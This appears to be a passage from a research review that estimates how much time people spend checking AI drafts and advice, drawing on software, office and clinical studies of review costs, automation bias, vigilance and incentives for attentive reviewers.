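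People's own estimates are far higher. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because people also use AI for tasks that are quick but not very important. METR doubts that the gains are this large, partly because the developers in the first experiment had judged their own speed so badly. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR (2026) also had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using a coding assistant and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

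The early slowdown is therefore poor evidence about the tools of late 2026. The gap between perceived and measured speed may last longer. It matters for checking because a person who can't tell whether AI saves her time will find it hard to judge how much of that time to spend checking its output.

### Review and redo in office and clinical work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated in *GDPval* how long it takes to check office work. GDPval is a benchmark built at OpenAI from tasks in 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. On 220 of the tasks, experts estimated that they needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves. An expert took 109 minutes to assess a finished piece of work.

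The simplest procedure is to try the AI once. The expert reads its draft and, if the draft is not good enough, does the whole task herself. Her expected time is

AI's time + 109 + (1 − w) × 404

where w is the share of drafts good enough to use. For w, Patwardhan and colleagues use the share of AI drafts that graders preferred to an expert's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per draft and won 39% of the comparisons, which gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, or 1.12 times the speed of working alone. Another procedure is to keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough.

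| Model and release | Drafts preferred to the expert's | Speed of the AI alone | Speed with one attempt | Speed with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 (April 2025) | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o produced drafts 327 times as fast as an expert, but an expert who used it would have finished later than one who worked alone, because reviewing its many unusable drafts would have taken more time than the good ones saved. More capable models have appeared since GPT-5. By the formula, a model as fast as GPT-5, with the same 109 minutes of review, would double an expert's speed if about 78% of its drafts were good enough. If every draft were good enough, the expert would work 3.6 times as fast, and working much faster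 than that would require quicker review.

These are calculations, not observations of people at work. They probably understate the gain in some respects, because an expert might repair a weak draft instead of starting again, and many of the losing drafts were still usable. They overstate it in others, because they assume that a review finds every fault, and Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, a category that included harmful or dangerously wrong work.

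The same arithmetic shows why it is harder to save time on short pieces of writing, such as replies to patients. Suppose a doctor needs 3 minutes to write a reply and 2 minutes to read a draft and check it against the patient's record. If she has to write her own reply whenever a draft is unusable, the drafts save time only when more than two thirds of them are usable. If she can instead repair a bad draft in 1 minute, she loses no time even when every draft needs repair. For such messages, the time each repair takes can matter more than the number of faulty drafts. A draft of a long clinical note can save more writing time, but it also contains more statements to check.

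AI can also improve clinical work while slowing it down. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Lijo includes in his comparison, physicians using GPT-4 took 119 seconds longer per case but scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning. The trial tested AI as an aid to decisions about patient care, not as a writer of notes. It measured quality with a score instead of an error rate, so nobody can calculate from the published result how many minutes physicians spent to avoid one error.

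### When drafts outnumber reviewers

AI can produce more drafts on demand, but the people who check them have a fixed number of hours. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) observed the effect of this limit at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

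After ten months, the company had nearly reached its target and labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many requests as before, and people didn't have time to review all the code. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more requests than human review. Human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment.

The company's quality measures, the rates at which developers reversed changes or fixed them afterwards, stayed flat. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had added little, or automated review replaced it well enough. But a developer has to notice a fault before reversing a change, so problems that emerge slowly, such as code that nobody understands, would not yet appear in these figures. He and colleagues cannot settle this with data from a single company, especially one unusually favourable to AI.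 They do show that the amount of completed work can double while much of the checking moves from people to software, a shift that is not visible in a count of completed work.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar but weaker pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of it. This gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, which suggests that it reflects the habits of some very active contributors more than a general relaxation of standards.

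### Making a check cheaper

If reviewers are short of time, an institution can buy a more accurate AI or make the AI's output easier to check. The table uses the search model to compare these options. It starts from an error rate of 10% and Lijo's costs, then halves either the error rate or the average time to find an error. The last column gives the total time for checking, repairs and escaped errors.

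| Case | Error rate | Average time to find an error | Best checking time | Escaped errors | Total minutes per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 5 min | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 18.3 |
| AI twice as accurate | 5% | 5 min | 8.9 min | 0.85% | 14.4 |
| Output twice as easy to check | 10% | 2.5 min | 7.9 min | 0.42% | 11.4 |

Both changes save time, but only easier checking reduces the number of escaped errors. The advantage of easier checking shrinks as the AI becomes more accurate. At an error rate of 1%, halving the search time saves only 1.2 minutes per draft overall. The optimal time to spend checking rises from 50 seconds to just over 2 minutes, because checking was barely worthwhile before and is now a good use of time.

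Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reached a similar conclusion from experiments in which an AI gave people advice and explained it. Most of the explanations did little good, as in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation makes a team better than both the person and the AI alone only if it lets the person verify the answer. In their clearest example, an AI claims that a maze has a way out. If the AI gives no route, a person has to solve the maze to check the claim. If it draws the route, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

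Most explanations in these experiments instead showed which features had influenced the AI, for example by highlighting the words that made a hotel review look fake. A person can learn something about how the AI works from the highlighted words, but she still does not know whether the review is fake. Worse, explanations can increase people's trust in the AI even when its advice is wrong.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from such experiments. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five the team outperformed both the person and the AI. The team did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified experiments whose results had already appeared, so the pattern would be more convincing if someone used the same classification to predict the results of new experiments.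 Verification can also be partial, since a route drawn through a maze can prove that the maze has an exit, but a faulty route does not prove that it has none.

How carefully people check also depends on how much an error would harm them. One of the five successful results came from a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), which Lijo cites as evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. The search model implies the same behaviour. At an error rate of 10%, the best checking time is 24 minutes if a missed error wastes 6,000 minutes, 12 minutes if it wastes 600, and zero if it wastes only 60. Some of the careless reliance on AI that researchers see in low-stakes experiments may therefore be a sensible use of effort. People might check more carefully in a hospital, but only if they felt the stakes themselves and had the time.

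Supporting material for a draft should save at least as much time as it takes to read. If an explanation takes 3 minutes to read and halves the time needed to find an error, it saves almost 7 minutes at an error rate of 10%, but at 1% it takes more time than it saves. An explanation that does not help the reader find errors only adds reading time, and if it also makes her more confident, she will check less and miss more errors.

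Sources help when they lead straight to the evidence. If a sentence in a clinical note links to the matching moment in the recording, the doctor can compare the two in seconds. A reference to a 40-page guideline leaves her to do most of the searching. Fok and Weld note that a passage from a trusted source can also confirm a simple factual answer. But these links don't show what the note has left out. To find omissions, the doctor needs a list made from the recording, such as every medicine and allergy mentioned, with a mark beside those missing from the note.

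A programmer can rerun tests after every change with almost no effort. But tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and if the same AI wrote both the code and the tests, both may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task. The programmer then has to check the tests as well, which is still worthwhile if they are much shorter than the code or make it clear what the program should do.

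A warning to be careful may change very little because it provides no evidence. Lijo told some of his AI reviewers to treat claims about the drafts' accuracy as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the claimed 3% error rate as unverified but did not look anything up.

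## Sustained monitoring and longer deliberation

Many AI systems give people information for a decision rather than a draft to check. They mark a suspicious area on a scan, raise an alarm about a patient or suggest a diagnosis, and a person still has to decide. That person has to stay alert for rare errors and think longer when the AI's advice conflicts with their own view.

Alarms can take up a lot of staff time while achieving little. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Only 12% of the alarms were correct, and the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. If a nurse spent 5 minutes on each alarm, she would need about 42 minutes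 to find one true case. She would also have to keep monitoring patients without an alarm, because most of the sepsis cases would be among them.

### Watching for rare errors

During a long watch, people get worse at detecting what they are watching for, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that it may affect clinicians who use AI. If the AI is rarely wrong, clinicians may watch it less closely over time and miss its few errors.

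Norman Mackworth demonstrated the effect in 1948. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial in equal steps, one per second, and reported each double step, which occurred 12 times in half an hour. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Their performance changed little after that.

Clinicians do not always show this decline. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2024) analysed the work of 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women. As the experts worked through a batch, they became faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in the share of cancers they found. They were actively searching one scan after another, whereas Mackworth's volunteers had to wait for something to happen. A nurse supervising a usually reliable monitoring system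 has a task more like the volunteers'.

Rare errors are harder to find, even when people don't have to watch for long, and this affects clinicians. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a screening clinic's normal workload over nine months. Cancer remained rare in that workload, and the radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. When radiologists read the same scans in a session where half the scans showed cancer, they missed 12%. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report something.

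If an AI errs in one case in a hundred, its errors are about as rare as cancers are in screening. A clinician checking it may therefore miss a larger share of its errors than she would if it erred more often. Nobody in the mammogram experiment was checking an AI, so the size of the effect could differ with AI errors. But a test in which the AI errs often will probably overestimate how well people catch its mistakes in everyday use.

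### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong and to miss what it fails to flag. Dratsch and colleagues, whose experiment Sánchez describes, measured the first tendency in 27 radiologists. The radiologists assigned a category of suspicion to each of 50 mammograms. For each one, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

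| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment included no readings without a suggestion, so it does not measure how much the wrong suggestions reduced their accuracy. A sensible person who relies on a mostly accurate adviser will sometimes follow wrong advice. This is a bias only if she gives the advice more weight than its record justifies. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

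In an eye-tracking study, ten readers from the British breast-screening service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Sánchez treats this result as preliminary because the study was small and contained unusually many AI errors.

Even so, these figures allow a rough estimate of how much the prompts would have to help with the cancers the AI does find. Suppose that an AI misses one cancer in ten and that, with the prompts, readers detect 39% of these missed cancers instead of 71%. The prompts must then raise detection of the other nine by about 3.6 percentage points to make up for the loss. The required gain is smaller if the AI misses fewer cancers, so automation bias alone is a poor reason to reject a very accurate system.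 But automation bias does make the AI and the human more likely to miss cancers in the same patients, which removes some of the protection that having both should provide.

### What it takes to keep people attentive

Inattention may also be a reasonable response to incentives. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés, some of them with recommendations from an AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the weaker AI were more alert and more independent. Collins asks in *Human-AI collaboration* whether it might be better for the human to be inattentive. Extra attention is worthwhile only if it improves the final choice, and a person who overrules a good AI can easily make that choice worse.

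Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) describe a "human-AI contracting paradox" in which it costs an employer more to keep the person supervising an AI vigilant as the AI becomes more reliable. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

Suppose that a company pays people to correct labels drafted by an AI. A worker's effort, e, runs from 0, when she accepts every label unread, to 1, when she catches every error. She catches a share e of the errors, and the effort costs her the equivalent of e²/2 dollars per label. The AI errs with probability p. If the company pays R dollars for each correct label and cannot see how hard she works, she chooses the effort that maximises

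R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

The solution is e = R × p, where e is the share of the AI's errors the reviewer catches, R is her pay for each correct label, and p is the AI's error rate. To keep her catching half of the errors, the company has to pay 0.5/p per correct label, which is $5 if the AI errs on 10% of labels and $50 if it errs on 1%. The pay has to be this high because she would receive nearly all of it without checking any labels.

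Random spot checks do not solve the problem, since most of the labels the company checks would have been correct anyway. Yin and colleagues prove that when pay depends only on whether the final answers are correct, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. If pay is proportional to the number of correct answers, the required pay grows at least as fast as 1/p. For more complicated rules, the proven minimum grows more slowly, but still without limit.

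This result can be reconciled with the search model, in which a better AI needs less checking, if the company adjusts the effort it asks of workers to the AI's error rate. The search model gives the best amount of effort, whereas Bastani and Cachon ask what it takes to get people to supply effort. If an escaped error costs the company $5, the best effort in the example is 5 × p, which falls as the AI improves.

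| AI error rate | Pay per correct label to keep effort at 0.5 | Best effort | Pay per correct label for the best effort | Loss avoided per label by the best effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | 0.5 | $5 | $0.25 |
| 1% | $50 | 0.05 | $5 | $0.0025 |
| 0.1% | $500 | 0.005 | $5 | $0.000025 |

The pay for the best effort stays at $5, but the benefit almost disappears. With an AI that errs on 1% of labels, the company would spend about $5 per label to avoid a loss of a quarter of a cent. Unless the pay also buys other work, the company would do better to accept the errors. The problem is worst where a law or a hospital's policy requires the same careful review however good the AI becomes, because the institution must then pay the rising amounts in the second column.

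*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Knowledge at Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, says managers may respond by delaying a better AI, relying on it entirely or choosing a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. It recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people can concentrate on the tasks where the AI is likely to fail.

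A better AI can also increase the total amount of checking if people use it to produce more work. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes this argument about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, which cannot control how much AI-assisted material people send them. He considers hospitals less exposed because their caseloads limit how many AI-assisted diagnoses staff have to review.

### Planted errors, fines and bonuses

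Yin and colleagues propose that the company plant errors in a small share of tasks and pay workers a bonus for correcting them. In the labelling example, it could plant errors in 5% of the labels and pay $10 for each one corrected. The worker would then choose an effort of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, whatever the AI's own error rate. She would correct half of the planted errors, so the bonuses would cost an average of 25 cents per label.

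Planting errors might also counteract the effect of rarity. If the AI errs on 1% of the labels, the planted errors raise the share of wrong labels to about 6%, so the worker finds errors more often. But the method works only if planted errors look like natural ones, and time spent correcting them produces no useful labels. A hospital would also have to remove every planted error before anyone treated the patient.

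The company has other options if it can relax the proof's assumptions. It could pay workers a bonus for each of the AI's own errors they correct. This would also cost 25 cents per label on average, but the company would need to know the right answer for every label, and at an error rate of 1% each bonus would have to be $50. It could also fine workers for errors they miss, which the proof excludes by assuming that pay never falls below zero. A $50 fine would lead to the same effort and cost the worker 25 cents per label on average. For doctors, the risk of a lawsuit may act somewhat like this fine.

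The model describes hospitals less well than labelling companies. Few clinicians are paid for each correct diagnosis, and most care about their patients. A salaried doctor may check carefully without a bonus, but she has other patients who need her attention. The more reliable the AI becomes, the less often she sees any benefit from taking time away from them to check it.

### Supervisors who never learn whether the machine is better

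The best amount of checking depends on how good the AI is, and a supervisor may not be able to learn this from her own cases. De Véricourt and Gürkan, in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, study a decision-maker who finds out whether a machine was right only if she acts. A dermatologist, for example, gets a pathologist's report only on the moles she removes. They call this "verification bias".

Suppose the dermatologist's machine is one of two kinds, and her own accuracy lies between theirs. The better kind flags 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless moles, while the worse kind flags 80% of cancers and 20% of harmless moles. Of 100 suspicious moles, 30 are cancers. While she trusts the machine, she removes only the moles it flags. If it is the better kind, she removes 27 cancers and 7 harmless moles.

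Each biopsy that finds cancer multiplies the odds that she has the better machine by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and each that finds a harmless mole multiplies them by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If she kept trusting the machine through all 34 biopsies, the odds would fall to about a fifth of their starting value, even though she does have the better machine. The machine also correctly left 63 harmless moles alone. Knowing this would have more than restored her confidence, but she never finds out.

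As her trust falls, she goes back to removing the moles she considers suspicious. She then gets pathology reports on some moles that the machine did not flag. She sees that it was often right about these, and her trust recovers until she follows it again. De Véricourt and Gürkan prove that this cycle never ends if the share of cases that need action is below a threshold. With these figures the threshold is about 40%, well above the share of cancers among the 100 moles. If more than about 60% of cases need action, she may instead settle permanently on trusting a machine that is worse than she is.

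ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, an account of the research, points out that people who overrule a machine do not necessarily mistrust machines inherently and may simply lack the evidence to judge it. A missed cancer often surfaces later, though perhaps at another clinic and too late to help the patient. A clinic can reduce the bias in what its dermatologists see by following up a sample of the moles that nobody removed. This adds to the cost of monitoring, but seeing more of their own cases is no substitute for this follow-up, because those cases have the same bias.

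### Thinking longer about advice

Longer deliberation should help a clinician decide when to follow the AI. The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is the most detailed test of how clinicians combine AI advice with their own judgment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past cases and estimated the probability of various conditions. The experiment varied whether they saw an AI's predicted probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

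The clinical history improved their performance. According to an earlier version of the study, they took slightly longer per case with the AI predictions and did no better on average. However, the predictions tended to help when the AI was confident and to do harm when it was uncertain.

A made-up example shows how the radiologists' correlation neglect interacts with their habit of giving the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call "automation neglect". Suppose that a radiologist's own reading raises the odds of pneumonia by a factor of 4, and that the AI's prediction would do the same on its own. She should multiply the odds by 16 if the two rest on different evidence, but by only 4 if both rest on the same shadow in the scan. If she counts the AI at half weight and assumes that it is independent of her own reading, she multiplies them by 4 × √4 = 8 in both cases, which is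 too cautious in the first and too confident in the second. She may not realise which case she is in.

Someone can give advice too little weight on average and still follow it in many of the cases where it is wrong. The evidence of automation neglect can therefore be consistent with the automation bias in the mammogram experiment. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reanalysed the radiologists' data, also found evidence of neglect. The experiments also presented advice differently. Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists a single category after ten perfect suggestions, while Agarwal and colleagues showed them probabilities from a real AI. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its clinicians trust AI too much, and has to measure how often they wrongly follow it and how often they wrongly overrule it before it pays for a remedy.

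### Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's

Cognitive forcing counters excessive trust in AI by making people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 people who replaced ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates. In one version, participants chose before seeing the AI's suggestion; in another, they had to wait for it; and in the third, they saw it only if they asked.

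People who used these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than those who received the AI's answer with an explanation, but they still followed some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy thinking hard. An institution that introduces cognitive forcing may therefore face resistance from its staff and see the least improvement in those who need it most.

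*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested the first version on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional judgment first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, and they found its advice less useful. The procedure did not make them slower, perhaps because they had to form a view of the scan anyway.

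Committing to an answer first appears to make people defend it, which helps only if they would otherwise defer too much. In the study by Campagner and colleagues, clinicians also committed first and often lost accuracy by overruling an AI that was right. Cognitive forcing could make matters worse for radiologists who already give AI predictions too little weight. A hospital might still ask for a first judgment in a sample of cases, because it needs a record of what clinicians would have decided alone to calculate any gain.

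### Extra marks and extra polyps

Colonoscopy involves less deliberation, because an endoscopist can look again at a marked spot within seconds. Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks suspected polyps on the screen while she slowly withdraws the endoscope. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of CADe. A meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients found that CADe increased the adenoma detection rate by 20%. This is the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Withdrawal took an average of 9 seconds longer with CADe.

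The added time is small. If endoscopists find an adenoma in 40% of patients without CADe, a 20% increase means 80 more such patients per 1,000 examinations. Withdrawal takes 150 minutes longer in total, or less than two minutes per additional patient. Other studies found no added time. But most of the extra adenomas are very small, and the trials did not measure how many cancers their removal prevents.

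Unnecessary removals may be the larger burden. In the same meta-analysis, CADe increased the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless, by 39%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI does not easily distinguish them from adenomas. Each removal takes time and carries a small risk of bleeding, and a pathologist may have to examine the tissue. A Danish trial with 795 participants found no significant increase in the removal of harmless tissue, but it was much smaller than the meta-analysis.

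A hospital that counts only withdrawal time would therefore overstate the net gain. The marks direct the endoscopist's attention with little effort on her part, but she still has to decide whether to remove what they show her. If she removes a doubtful polyp to be safe, the burden of the uncertainty shifts to the patient and the pathologist. Distinguishing polyps more accurately might increase the net gain more than marking more of them.

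### Reading fewer scans twice

Breast screening provides the strongest evidence that AI can reduce monitoring without reducing quality. The Swedish MASAI trial compared standard double reading with a procedure in which an AI scored each examination for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most examinations, and two read those with the highest scores.

Sánchez describes the results for almost 106,000 women. The 44% cut in reading workload is roughly 880 fewer readings per 1,000 women, yet radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with the AI and 5.0 without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups in the trial's interim analysis, so the improvement did not come from recalling many more healthy women for further tests.

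The trial also counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings, to check whether readers were missing dangerous cancers even as they detected more cancers overall. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the AI group did no worse. Counting interval cancers also reduces the verification bias that de Véricourt and Gürkan describe, because it reveals some of the cancers the programme failed to act on.

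The trial covered one national programme and one AI system. It did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. It measured the reduction in workload by counting readings, which does not show how tiring each one was. Still, the trial is a strong counterexample to the idea that a human-AI team must devote more attention to make fewer errors.

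### Directing deliberation

Cognitive forcing requires extra thought in every case, while MASAI uses the second reader only for cases where another look is more likely to matter. The invented clinic from earlier sets λ at 0.005 errors per minute. Suppose its team makes 6 errors in 100 cases, and two more minutes of deliberation would correct a quarter of the errors in the cases that receive them.

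| Where the clinic adds two minutes | Errors corrected | Extra minutes | Net gain per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 cases | 1.5 | 200 | 0.5 errors |
| 20 cases that contain 4 of the errors | 1.0 | 40 | 0.8 errors |
| 20 cases chosen at random | 0.3 | 40 | 0.1 errors |

Directed deliberation corrects fewer errors than deliberating on every case, but its net gain is higher because it takes a fifth of the time. The advantage depends on how well the clinic picks the cases, and a clinic that picks them at random gains almost nothing.

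*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested ways of dividing cases between people and an AI in an online fact-checking experiment. People made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy. The best policy let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, who also saw its prediction. Showing them the prediction added a negligible benefit, so nearly all of the improvement came from dividing the cases.

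A confident AI can still be wrong, and under this policy no person would see the error. MASAI is more cautious because at least one radiologist reads every scan. This takes more time but gives some protection against missing cancers that the AI scores as low risk. A clinic choosing between these designs needs to know how often the AI is confidently wrong, which it can learn only by having people examine some of the confident cases too. They should preferably do this without seeing the AI's answer, since the eye-tracking study suggests that readers are more likely to miss a cancer if the AI has not flagged it.

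Even well-directed deliberation achieves little if the person cannot resolve the question. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that an endoscopist can quickly inspect a marked area, whereas checking a complex diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial did not test this explanation. If it is correct, a hospital should send difficult diagnoses to a specialist or to someone with more evidence, such as another test result, instead of asking the same physician to think for longer.

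## Training, experience and model updates

A dermatologist who has worked with the same classifier for a year may check its outputs faster than she did in her first week. Ferrario and colleagues describe a model case in which the burden of working with a classifier decreases as the dermatologist's expertise increases. She reviews the cases in which she and the classifier disagreed, asks colleagues when its output conflicts with clinical knowledge, and routinely attends courses on AI in dermatology. Her clinic runs audits and training sessions that compare the accuracy of the AI, the dermatologists and the human-AI teams.

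Ferrario and colleagues assume this decrease rather than measure it. The courses, audits and case reviews are also interaction costs, so the total burden falls only if they save the dermatologist more checking time than she and the clinic spend on them.

### Knowing the task and knowing the system

The dermatologist's expertise could be her skill in dermatology or her knowledge of this particular classifier. Skill in dermatology helps her recognise a wrong answer quickly, which shortens the average time to find an error in Lijo's search model. Halving that time from 5 minutes to 2.5 reduces the best checking time from 12.3 minutes to 7.9 and halves the number of escaped errors.

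Knowing the classifier helps her decide where to look. Suppose an AI errs in 10% of drafts overall, but in 40% of one kind, which makes up a fifth of the total, and in 2.5% of the rest. With Lijo's costs, someone who knows only the average should check every draft for 12.3 minutes. Someone who knows the rate for each kind should check each risky draft for 19.3 minutes and each of the others for 5.4 minutes, an average of 8.2 minutes. This takes a third less time, and errors escape in 0.85% of drafts either way.

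Dermatologists build up skill over a career, and it remains useful when their clinic changes its software, but they have to learn a new classifier from scratch. A dermatologist with 20 years in practice can therefore be a beginner with the classifier, while a recent graduate who trained with it may know its weak points but be slow to see that a particular answer is wrong.

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 Thai radiologists who had used AI daily on chest X-rays for four years. One said they had learned what the AI often gets wrong and recheck those findings, and another said they know which findings it handles well or badly. A radiologist with 28 years in practice thought newly graduated doctors were more likely to accept the AI's outputs without question. These accounts support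 both ways of saving time, but they are the radiologists' own impressions, and nobody timed their work. All 11 had used AI for the same length of time, so the interviews can't show how long it took them to learn its weaknesses.

Use alone may not teach people where a system fails. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people relied less on a language model that gave unhelpful advice, but most still relied on it somewhat. Their reliance fell to about chance level only when they were already very confident in their own answer and received feedback that the model was consistently unhelpful. There was little sign that reliance grew over repeated trials, which is some evidence that people don't automatically become complacent. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback can fail. People may not change their opinion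 of the AI, may change it too little, or may change it but keep relying on the AI as before. Clinic staff could therefore describe an AI's weaknesses correctly when asked, yet not act on that knowledge.

### Reading times in routine work

Few studies follow the same clinicians through months of AI use. One of the larger ones, *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed 11 radiologists reading 18,680 chest X-rays between September and December 2021. For two months they could see the results of a commercial AI, and for the other two months the software hid them. The radiologists took an average of 13.3 seconds per X-ray with the AI and 14.8 seconds without it. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 31 chest X-rays a day, the average among the Thai radiologists, saves about 46 seconds a day.

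The radiologists saved time only on X-rays where the AI found nothing abnormal. They read these in 10.8 seconds with the AI's result and 13.1 seconds without it. When the AI found something, they took about 18.5 seconds either way. On the X-rays they read faster, they had to notice any abnormality without a prompt from the AI. The comparison is between reading with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists got faster as they gained experience with it.

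Karthikeyan, Delfino and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, followed one surgeon with nine years' experience for three years before and one year after his hospital introduced CADe to mark suspected polyps. The average time he took to withdraw the endoscope fell from 10.4 minutes to 9.3 minutes with CADe. His adenoma detection rate went from 35% to 31%, a difference that could be due to chance.

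Karthikeyan and colleagues conclude that the endoscopist saved time without any loss of quality. But with 814 patients, a 95% confidence interval for the change in his detection rate runs from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so a substantial loss remains possible. The paper offers three explanations for the shorter withdrawals. In the earlier period he had removed more polyps with a wire snare, which takes longer. CADe may have helped him find polyps again after he lost sight of them while preparing his instruments. He may also have improved with practice. A fourth possibility is that he looked less carefully because he expected CADe to mark what he missed.

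### What novices and experts gain

Many more studies compare people with different levels of experience at one point in time. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 58 volunteers on a citizen-science website watched video clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and judged whether the blood was flowing or stalled, first alone and then with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate* (Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies with CADe in 2020 with earlier ones at the same hospital. Its trainees had done fewer than 500 colonoscopies and its experts more than 2,000.

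Three studies of medical images made similar comparisons. They covered brain scans for aneurysms (*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*), mammograms in Singapore (*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*) and X-rays that surgeons use to judge how mature a patient's skeleton is (*From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*).

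| Task | Measure | Least experienced or weakest, without AI → with AI | Most experienced or strongest, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-vessel clips | Accuracy | 51% → 67% | 88% → 88% |
| Colonoscopy | Adenoma detection rate | 21.5% → 42.9% | 33.3% → 39.8% |
| Brain aneurysms | Share of aneurysms found | 69% → 100% | 94% → 97% |
| Mammograms | Accuracy | 75.8% → 78.9% | 82.3% → 83.9% |
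| Spine X-rays | Accuracy | 72% → 86% | 86% → 88% |

The weaker group gained more in all five studies, and none of the gains in the last column is statistically significant. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found the same tendency in several other studies, though many of its experience groups had only one reader.

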